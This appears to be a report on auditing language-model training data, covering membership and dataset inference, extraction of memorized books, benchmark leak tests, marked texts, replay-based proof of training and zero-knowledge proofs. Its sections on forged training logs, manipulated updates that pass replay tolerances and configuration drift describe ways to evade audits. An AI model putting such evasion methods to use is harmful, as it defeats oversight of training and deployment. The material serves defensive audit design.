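An auditor can test the finished model for traces of training files that the developer never listed. Training usually leaves such traces because the model then assigns slightly higher probability to the text it was trained on than to comparable text it was not trained on.

| Test | What the auditor measures | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
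|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether one text is unusually probable | Probability of each token | Comparable texts from outside the training data, and ideally a similar model trained without the text |
| Dataset inference | Whether a whole collection is more probable than an unseen one | Probability of each token | An unseen collection of the same kind |
| Extraction | Whether the model reproduces a long passage exactly | Written answers, or probabilities for a finer version | The original text, and comparable unseen text |
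| Order test | Whether a benchmark's published order is more probable than shuffled orders | Probability of each token | A benchmark whose order is arbitrary |
| Marked text | Whether the published variant is more probable than the unpublished ones | Probability of each token | A random choice made before publication |

Commercial services often withhold token probabilities from customers, so the auditor should ask for them in the access agreement.

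### Membership inference

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. To score a text of *n* tokens, the auditor feeds it to the model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

score = (1/*n*) × sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it).

A high score may only mean that the text is easy to predict, like a standard software license. Several variants are designed to correct for this. Min-K% averages only the least predictable tokens. The zlib ratio compares the model's score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The reference ratio subtracts the text's score under a similar model that wasn't trained on that text.

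Some early tests were less successful than they first seemed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should count how many training examples a test catches when it wrongly flags at most one outside example in 1,000. Most tests of the time did poorly by that measure. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-examined Min-K%, a test that had scored an AUC close to 0.7 at telling old Wikipedia articles in the training data from newer ones outside it. AUC is the chance that a random training text ranks above a random outside text, so guessing gives 0.5. When both groups of articles came from the same period, the score fell to about 0.5. Min-K% also scored 0.7 at separating old articles from new ones when the model had trained on neither group, so it was detecting the articles' age.

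Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public. To the training data they added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The model's original developer had already run the same stage without these documents, and the resulting model served as the comparison that auditors normally lack.

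The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. This exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect is real but too small to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767, and with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, it detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Without a comparison model, no test had an AUC above 0.566.

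A catch rate of 3.8% is nearly useless for searching a large collection. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998, so more than 99% of its flags would be false. Detection is easier for repeated text. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers eight times, they caught 79% at the same false-positive rate, although this estimate is rough because it comes from about 100 pairs.

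In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got similar results when they ran 18 tests on four sizes of OLMo 2, with training and outside texts matched on features such as vocabulary and, where possible, date. Two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was the simple zlib ratio. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed AUCs by up to 0.42, so a careless choice of comparison texts can matter more than the choice of test.

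### Dataset inference

An author or publisher usually wants to know about a whole collection, which is easier to test because many weak signals can be pooled. In the OLMo experiment, the average difference within a pair was about 0.7 times its standard deviation, too small to judge a single pair. Averaging 13 pairs divides the noise by √13, or about 3.6, which makes the signal about 2.6 times the noise. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

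The test needed 13 pairs with a nearly perfect comparison model and 14 with a second model trained on the same data in a different order. It needed 87 with the version of the model from before this training stage, the only reference that an outsider could simply download.

Maini and colleagues introduced dataset inference for language models in 2024. The auditor collects suspect texts and comparable texts that the developer cannot have had, such as an author's unpublished drafts, and divides each group in half. The auditor fits a simple statistical model to the first halves to find the combination of membership scores that best separates the two groups, then applies that combination to the second halves and tests whether the suspect texts still look more like training data. Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The test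 detected the training data in every subset of the Pile at a 10% significance level, with no false positives, and needed only about 1,000 texts.

The method has been less reliable outside such clean conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports that the method gave the right answer in 28 of 32 trials on the Pile. The researchers then applied it to OLMo 2 and two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, using each benchmark's test questions as the unseen comparison. The results indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the benchmarks' training questions, but none had. A difference in style or difficulty between the two sets of questions probably caused these false positives.

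### Extraction of memorized text

A model that recites a long passage word for word gives evidence that a judge can read. In the standard test, the auditor supplies 50 tokens from a book and checks whether the model continues with exactly the next 50. With access to probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely that continuation is:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50).

A model that gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They tested 14 models on the full text of 200 books. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry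 Potter book, and passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. In a novel published after the model's training data ended, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations counted as extracted.

A model's written answers alone can sometimes be enough to show that a text was in its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. In single runs in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of a Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3% of the same book. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the book.

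Models can sometimes complete text they never trained on, so a match alone doesn't prove that a passage was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the examples of a run of consecutive dates and the terms of American presidents. Running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data shows how often this happens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with Wikipedia in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of passages it had never trained on, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

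Longer passages are much harder to guess, so the same comparison justified probability thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷ for 50-token passages from books with Llama 3.1 70B. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can therefore find memorized passages that the model would almost never write out.

Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model trained on it, but not where the developer got it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on a book that quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced those quotations, presumably because they appear all over the web. To connect a model to a particular source, an auditor needs passages that appear nowhere else.

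### The order test for leaked benchmarks

When a benchmark leaks into the training data, the leaked file can leave a trace even if each question seems unremarkable. The order test looks for that trace. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. To a model that never trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable than any other. The auditor calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders, and then works out

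*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the published order scores higher than all 999 shuffles, *p* is 1 in 1,000. Yonatan Oren and colleagues introduced the test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). They reported that it worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and on benchmarks of 1,000 questions that appeared a few times in the training data.

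The test doesn't require a comparison model, but the order of the questions must be arbitrary. If the questions were sorted by topic or difficulty, the model may assign a higher probability to the published order even without a leak. The test also misses leaks in which the questions appeared in the training data separately, in a different order, or reworded.

With CoDeC, a newer method, the auditor measures how the probability of a benchmark question changes when another question from the same benchmark comes before it. The added question usually raises the probability if the model is new to the benchmark, and raises it less, or even lowers it, if the model has trained on the benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC can distinguish broad types of source but gives similar scores to the parts of a benchmark that a model trained on and the parts it did not. Across 25 models, CoDeC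 and two forms of dataset inference gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such tests can support good records of where data came from but cannot yet replace them.

### The missing comparison model

To fairly accuse a developer of training on a text, an auditor must know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag that text if the model had *not* trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can determine this rate for commercial models. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the text, but outsiders don't have the data or the training method, and each run of a large model is extremely expensive.

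Auditors use substitutes, and each has a weakness. Texts written after the model's training data ended cover different events from earlier texts, as the Wikipedia tests showed. Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but the developer may have copied the source years earlier, so the earlier texts could also be missing from the training data. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can mislead because other web pages discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages that use the name.

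In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had deliberately left out of training still became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Including a paper in the training data added only about 2% more. A publisher that compared its papers with unrelated text could therefore mistake training on a competitor's journals for training on its own. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how an accused company could discredit an auditor in court by running the auditor's test on examples that closely resemble its training data and showing that the test wrongly flags many of them too.

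Newer methods control the error rate under a stated condition. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, score a long document in chunks because the evidence may be in only a few paragraphs. They rank its combined score against those of documents known to be absent from training, then produce a list of suspected training documents in which the expected share of false positives stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if the comparison documents come from the same population as the suspected ones, which an outsider can rarely show. A cooperative developer could ensure this by setting aside a random 1% of each source before training and committing to the list of what it set aside. This doesn't help with sources the developer hasn't disclosed, which interest the auditor most.

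### Marked texts

An auditor who makes a random choice before the developer collects any data can calculate the false-positive rate exactly. For example, the auditor writes a web page that contains an invented catalog number and prepares 1,000 versions that differ only in that number. The auditor uses a public source of random numbers to pick one version, publishes it, keeps the other 999 secret, and gives a third party a hash of the full list and the choice. A year later, the auditor calculates the probability that a new model assigns to each version, and the published one has the highest.

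If the model had no exposure to the page, the chance of this result is 1 in 1,000. The model may have odd preferences, and version 417 may be far more probable than the rest for reasons nobody understands. But the random draw had nothing to do with those preferences, so there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would pick version 417. The auditor doesn't need an untouched comparison model, because the 999 unpublished versions do that job. More generally, if the published version is among the top *k* of *N* versions, the false-positive rate is at most

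*k* / *N*.

If the published version ranked twelfth, the figure would be 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, which is much weaker evidence. The auditor must also count every attempt, because someone who checks the same page against 50 unexposed models has about a 5% chance of seeing the published version come first at least once.

The calculation assumes that the mark affects the rest of the web only through copies of the page. Other people are unlikely to write about a meaningless number that readers never see, such as one hidden in the page's code. If another site copies the whole page, the test can still detect exposure but cannot show which site the developer used. Publishers can also mark text through its wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher's software uses words from one list slightly more often. A model trained on the text then tends to do the same. According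 to Zhang and colleagues, auditors can detect this tendency even when only 5% of the training text carries the mark.

Marks cannot help a writer whose book is already in circulation. A developer's cleaning software may also delete a hidden number and keep the article around it. A single exposure may leave a trace too faint to detect, so the auditor might put the same number on many pages. Banaei and colleagues found that the average effect of inserting a scientific paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tried.

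### Forged training records

A developer can dispute a correct finding that a model was trained on a particular example by forging the training log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how. Each step of training uses a batch of examples to change the model's parameters slightly, and the log lists the batches and the resulting parameters. To hide an example, the developer tries many batches without it and replaces each batch that contained it with one that would have changed the parameters in almost the same way. An inspector who repeats the steps in the forged log gets the recorded parameters, within a small tolerance, and concludes that the developer could have trained the model without the disputed example.

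Kong and colleagues produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used small image models, so the percentages may not carry over to a large language model. The method failed for unusual examples because no other batch had the same effect. A random catalog number is unusual by design, so a finding based on a marked text may be harder to refute with a forgery, though Kong and colleagues did not test this.

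The forger needs to know which example is in dispute, so an auditor should give little weight to a log that first appears after the accusation. A log deserves more weight if the developer deposited its hashes during training, along with saved versions of the model that the auditor can use to check it.

### Why a negative result does not prove exclusion

Models memorize only part of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the book. An auditor who relied on extraction would have missed that Meta used all of it.

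Later training also weakens traces. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in roughly the first sixth of their training run had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end. Paraphrasing or translating a text before training removes the exact wording that most tests rely on. Filters on a commercial service can also block passages that the model has memorized.

The weight of a negative result depends on how often the test detects material that was used in training. Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability that a developer used a document at 50%. A negative result from the test that catches 3.8% of training documents and wrongly flags 1% of others lowers that probability only to 49.3%. For a test of a collection with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers it to about 17%. The auditor should therefore first try the test on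 material that the developer admits using. If the test misses most of it, a negative result on the disputed material is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use that material.

### The hacking score of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers sometimes cite a drop in a model's ability as evidence that they excluded certain material from its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

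The drop fits the claim, but it could have other causes. Moonshot might have trained the model to refuse some hacking requests, changed the rest of the training mix or used weaker tools in the second test. If each score came from one run of 100 tasks, chance alone would also produce a gap of at least 9.5 points (about 1.9 standard errors) about 5% of the time. Nor does the score prove that Moonshot removed *all* such material. The released model kept about five-sixths of the gain over Kimi K3, which could come from leftover hacking texts or from general programming skill.

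An auditor should also ask which stages of training the claim covers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes in the later stages. If so, any cyberattack material in the base model's original data would still have shaped the new model, even if Moonshot removed every such document from the later stages.

Moonshot could provide much better evidence if it kept the version that scored 90.5%, which would be close to the comparison model that auditors usually lack. It could give an auditor both versions, the list of removed documents and a set of similar documents that neither version trained on. If the removal worked, the released model should assign the removed documents a lower probability than the earlier version does, and the drop should be larger than for the similar documents. Even a small difference would be detectable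 when pooled over thousands of documents. This result would support the claim that Moonshot removed the listed documents, but a hacking manual missing from the list could still have been in the training data.

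## Checking the training run by re-execution and cryptographic proof

Tests of a finished model can show that a developer trained on a certain text, but they cannot show that it trained on nothing else. For that, an auditor has to check the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define this task as "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer presents a dataset and a set of weights (the values of all the model's parameters) and has to convince the auditor that training on exactly this dataset produced these weights. The check should nearly always pass honest developers and fail dishonest ones.

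Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined. The auditor can therefore use only a small fraction of the original computing power, and will almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of documents, so Choi and colleagues aim to catch lies about a substantial share of the data.

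### Proof of learning and the training transcript

Their method builds on proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the training steps that lead to the next, and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer saved. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to generate false records with little computation.

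Proof of training data has to meet a higher standard than proof in an ownership dispute, which only needs to stop forgers who use less compute than honest training would take. A developer that wants to hide its data may be willing to use more.

In Choi and colleagues' design, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. A transcript can mislead if the checkpoints don't come from the stated data. It can also mislead when every step is reproducible, if the developer has constructed a second dataset that leads to the same weights. Forgers did something similar with small image models, replacing incriminating batches with harmless ones.

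### The protocol step by step

1. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the list of hashes together with a short random number. A public formula turns the result into the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both completely.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, for example every 1,000 steps.
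3. The auditor receives the transcript, recomputes the starting weights and the order, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.
4. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment.
5. The auditor replays the segments that look suspicious, plus some random ones.

The main cheap test uses the fact that a model briefly fits its most recent training data better than other text. The auditor measures this with the loss, which is lower when the model finds a text more probable:

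memorization of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text.

Suppose held-out texts have an average loss of 3.00 at two neighboring checkpoints. A text from the training segment between them has a loss of 3.01 at the first checkpoint and 2.93 at the second. Its memorization rises from −0.01 to 0.07, which fits the claim that the developer trained on it in that segment. One text is weak evidence, so the auditor averages over many.

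Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an older OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. On average, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The pattern also appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, more clearly in the 1-billion-parameter version than in the 70-million-parameter one. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

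The auditor can use the same measurements to estimate the most declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out texts had a smaller rise in memorization during the segment. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold too. If 4% of the segment's declared texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished honest segments from those in which the researchers had skipped as little as 5% of the data. A high estimate doesn't prove skipping, but the auditor can use it to choose which segment to replay.

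The tests need four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the data. Measuring the loss on a text costs about a third as much as training on it, so the total is

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the cost of training.

Replays cost extra. After each one, the auditor computes

error = distance between replayed and reported weights / average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint.

If both sets of weights moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. Whether that is suspicious depends on how far apart honest replays end up.

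### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, ten of them are false, and the auditor replays 100 at random. Each false segment has a 90% chance of escaping the draw, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every false segment in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the chance of catching one falls to about 40%. To reach a 95% chance with perfect recognition, the auditor would have to replay about 260 segments, or a quarter of the run. If only one segment is false, replaying 100 gives a 10% chance of catching it.

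Larger forgeries are much easier to catch. If a tenth of a long run is false, 29 random replays give a 95% chance of finding some of it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested such odds on three kinds of small neural network with at most about 500,000 parameters. A simulated forger did only part of the training and invented the rest of the record, and the verifier replayed ten segments. When the forger invented 10% of the run, 31% to 49% of the forgeries passed, depending on the network. At 30%, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. The formula predicts pass rates of at most 35%, 3% and 0.1%, respectively.

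Replay accounted for nearly all the success in detecting forged runs in that experiment. Nguyen and colleagues also tried detectors that used only the training statistics the forger had reported, such as the size of each update. These rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A modest chance of detection may deter cheating if the penalty is large. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The trainer leaves a deposit and loses it if a replay fails. In the simplest calculation, a 5% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty exceeds 19 times the gain. At 65%, a penalty of a little over half the gain is enough. At either rate, a $1 million fine would not deter a developer that expects to earn billions from a model.

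### Why honest replays give different results

Two honest runs of the same program can end with different weights because computers round numbers. In a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the result is 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, perform thousands of additions in parallel, and different GPU models group them differently.

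*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four multiplications whose results should add up to 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0. Over a long training run, such differences accumulate and the weights computed on different chips diverge.

The simplest way to allow for error in honest replays is to accept any replay that ends close enough to the reported weights, but a wide tolerance leaves room for cheating. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance by replaying segments of an honest run and allowing ten times the largest error they saw. For one kind of network, the allowed error ranged from 5% to 84%, depending on the run. In one case, the forger did the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps and invented the rest. The segment passed because its error was 58% and the tolerance was 65%.

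Longer segments make the problem worse. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer that altered its updates to change a model's answers on chosen examples while staying within the allowed distance. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, the manipulation never worked when the verifier compared weights after every step. It worked on 31% of the examples with segments of 400 steps, and on all of them with segments of 2,000. Choi and colleagues used segments of 1,000 steps. The memorization test alone offered no protection, since the manipulation succeeded 86% of the time with or without it. This does not refute the full protocol, which also includes replays, but an auditor cannot leave out the replays to save money.

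Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients, the numbers the training program uses to change each parameter. They look at the whole distribution of differences between the replayed and reported gradients, because a single total distance can hide a large change to a few parameters. They set limits on acceptable differences using honest replays on ten types of GPU. With fixed training settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest steps failed the check, and the targeted manipulation never succeeded at any segment length they tried. Checking 5% of the run with a committee of five verifiers increased the computation by 14.3%. The tests trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, and they warn that the limits may not hold after substantial changes to the model, settings or hardware.

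Another response is to remove the differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer compute with extra digits, round regularly and log the direction of rounding wherever another chip might round the other way. An auditor who follows the log gets exactly the same weights as the developer. This worked across three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The logs are large, and Su and colleagues report that the method needs over 1,000 times as much storage as theirs.

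Exact replay also makes disputes easy to settle. If an auditor repeats a run and gets different weights, the two sides can find where the runs first diverge by comparing checkpoint hashes, halving the range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch where the runs diverge. But the auditor must first pay for a full repeat, so this is more useful for a serious accusation than for a routine audit.

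Badash and colleagues' method doesn't need logs. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and group numbers, and wrote software that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. It matched them bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They have not yet extended it to a whole model or to training spread over many machines.

### Attacks on the transcript and their repairs

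Most of the repairs below come from Choi and colleagues, and the last two come from Nguyen and colleagues.

| What a dishonest developer might do | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Train on undisclosed data first, and present the result as the random starting weights | Derive the starting weights from the hash of the dataset |
| Choose or reorder data so that a false run ends at the real weights | Derive the order from the same hash |
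| Join the beginning of one run to the end of another | Look for a sudden jump in the weights and for missing traces of earlier data, then replay the join |
| Disguise the join with invented checkpoints | Test whether each checkpoint shows memorization of its own segment |
| Add undeclared data | Replay random segments and those in which the weights moved unusually far |
| Skip declared data | Estimate the skipped share from memorization, then replay |
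| Commit to the segments of one run and deliver the model from another | Check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the delivered model |
| Train honestly until the checks are over, then cheat | Draw the segments only after the developer has committed to the whole run |

Fixing the starting weights works only for a model trained from scratch. If a developer builds on an existing model, as Moonshot reportedly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the auditor also needs the transcript of the earlier run.

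Small amounts of undeclared data are the hardest to detect. The memorization test cannot find them because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of code. In both cases the weights moved noticeably further than in neighboring segments, and a replay exposed the difference. But Choi and colleagues concede that the protocol would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers planted in a model.

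How easily extra data can be detected depends on where it is added. In the earlier example, 10 million medical records made up 0.1% of the training tokens. If they were all added to one of 1,000 segments, they would double that segment's data, and the resulting jump in the weights would probably reveal them. Spread evenly over the run, they would add only 0.1% to each segment, one-fiftieth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested.

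In reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers build leading models, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The developer cannot hash data that doesn't exist yet, so Choi and colleagues' defense against a second, false dataset does not apply.

Replay also exposes trade secrets, because the auditor sees the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor will keep them secret. They suggest running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer would hand over only hashes in advance, then bring the files to the cluster. The auditor also needs hardware that can run the segment, which may be hard to find for a very large model. The developer could repeat the segment itself and save checkpoints more often, until each piece is small enough for the auditor's machines.

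### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It belongs to a family of methods called verifiable computing. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that these methods prove a computer carried out a computation correctly, and that checking the proof typically takes much less computing than repeating the computation.

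In a proof of training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, and declares the training program and the starting point. The developer then proves that running this program on the committed data produces the committed weights. The data, the weights and all intermediate results stay hidden. The check needs no error tolerance because the proof covers exact whole-number arithmetic.

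A classic method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, shows how checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The auditor instead picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*.

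This takes about 50 million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, the chance that the test passes despite any error in C is at most 1/*p*. Proof systems use related random tests on committed values, so the auditor never sees the matrices.

Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part because the developer must prove the model's predictions, gradient calculations and weight updates for every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the computational overhead of earlier systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove training steps of image models, and DPproof, which proves that training followed a privacy method. The table also includes Akgül and colleagues' system for fine-tuning language models.

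| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A whole training run | Simple statistical model, 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 30 seconds |
| DPproof | A whole training run | Simple statistical model, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | 100 hours, with the auditor online |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
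| Kaizen | One training step | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes, plus 4 for the commitment | 0.13 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Small addition to a language model | 17–31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
| Liang and colleagues | A test result, without the training | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds, plus 2 to 3.5 minutes for the commitment | Under 0.5 seconds |

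Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take about six months. Kaizen's model is also a twelfth the size of GPT-2, and each of its steps covers only 16 images.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because the developer can leave the original model fixed and train only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. At Akgül and colleagues' speed, proving 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Their system combines the proofs for all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes. It can also prove that the developer kept to a quota for each data source, and can hide which examples went into each batch. The approximations that make the proof practical raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The proof starts from a public model, so it doesn't show what that model was trained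 on.

Liang and colleagues handle much larger models, up to 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds, but they prove a finished model's loss, not its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them. The reported times are sums of separate measurements for the main operations, on made-up inputs 512 tokens long. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm a simple test score, or to run a membership test on a model whose weights the developer won't share. That membership test would leave the same uncertainty about training data as any other.

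### Re-execution and proof compared

| | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 1.3% of training for the cheap tests, plus the share of the run that the auditor replays | Minutes per step for small image models; checking usually takes under a second |
| Secrecy | The auditor sees the data, code and weights | The auditor sees none of the hidden data or weights |
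| Trust needed | The auditor keeps secrets, sets a sound tolerance and draws segments that the developer cannot predict | The cryptography is sound and the software has no serious bugs |
| What it can miss | Segments that the auditor doesn't draw, and changes within the tolerance | False descriptions of the data, and anything that happened before the proved steps |
| Largest tests described here | Full training of models with just over 100 million parameters, and fine-tuning of part of a 4-billion-parameter model | Single steps of a 10-million-parameter image model, and small additions to language models |
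| Readiness for frontier models | Possible in principle for a sample of segments | Far too slow for full training |

The rule of thumb for training operations puts the GPT-2 run at about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. California's transparency law applies above 10²⁶, about 15 million times as many. Replay can at least be scaled up, because its cost is a fixed share of the original run's cost. If a run cost $100 million, replaying 100 of its 1,000 segments would cost about $10 million. That is more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-3 audit. If the developer saved checkpoints more often, the segments would be shorter, and replaying the same number of them would cost less. The chance of catching a forger who fakes a given share of the run would stay about the same, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints.

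For now, the most realistic check on a large training run is to replay a few dozen random segments on the developer's own premises. This would probably catch a developer that had fabricated a tenth of its record, but not one that had secretly added a single private database. Cryptographic proofs are closer to practical use for fine-tuning than for large training runs, particularly when a hospital or bank cannot show its data to an auditor. Chips that sign reports of what they run could offer another way to check training, but auditors would have to trust the chip.

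A proof of training, like a hash, doesn't show that the developer has described the data accurately. An auditor who replays segments has access to the dataset and can search it for medical records. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the files hidden, so the developer would also have to prove that it ran the search, and the auditor would have to trust that the search program can recognize a medical record.

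## Showing that the audited model is the deployed model

Even after an auditor has checked how a developer trained a model and what the model can do, customers may be using a different system. The developer's servers may run different weights, or the same weights with a new system prompt, a looser filter or an extra tool. Test scores, safety cases and training records describe the system the auditor examined, so they are evidence about the deployed product only if the auditor can show that the two match.

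### How the audited system and the product come apart

A developer usually runs many systems at once. Brundage and colleagues list internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for single customers, and copies of the weights in customers' own data centers. One form of abstraction error, which they call "portfolio blindness", is to examine the most visible or best-behaved of these systems and miss a riskier one.

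Even a single system changes after the audit, a problem called configuration drift. The weights may stay the same while the developer edits the system prompt, relaxes a filter, gives the model memory or a new tool, or changes the search engine it uses. Routing rules can also send some users to a different model, perhaps only at busy times.

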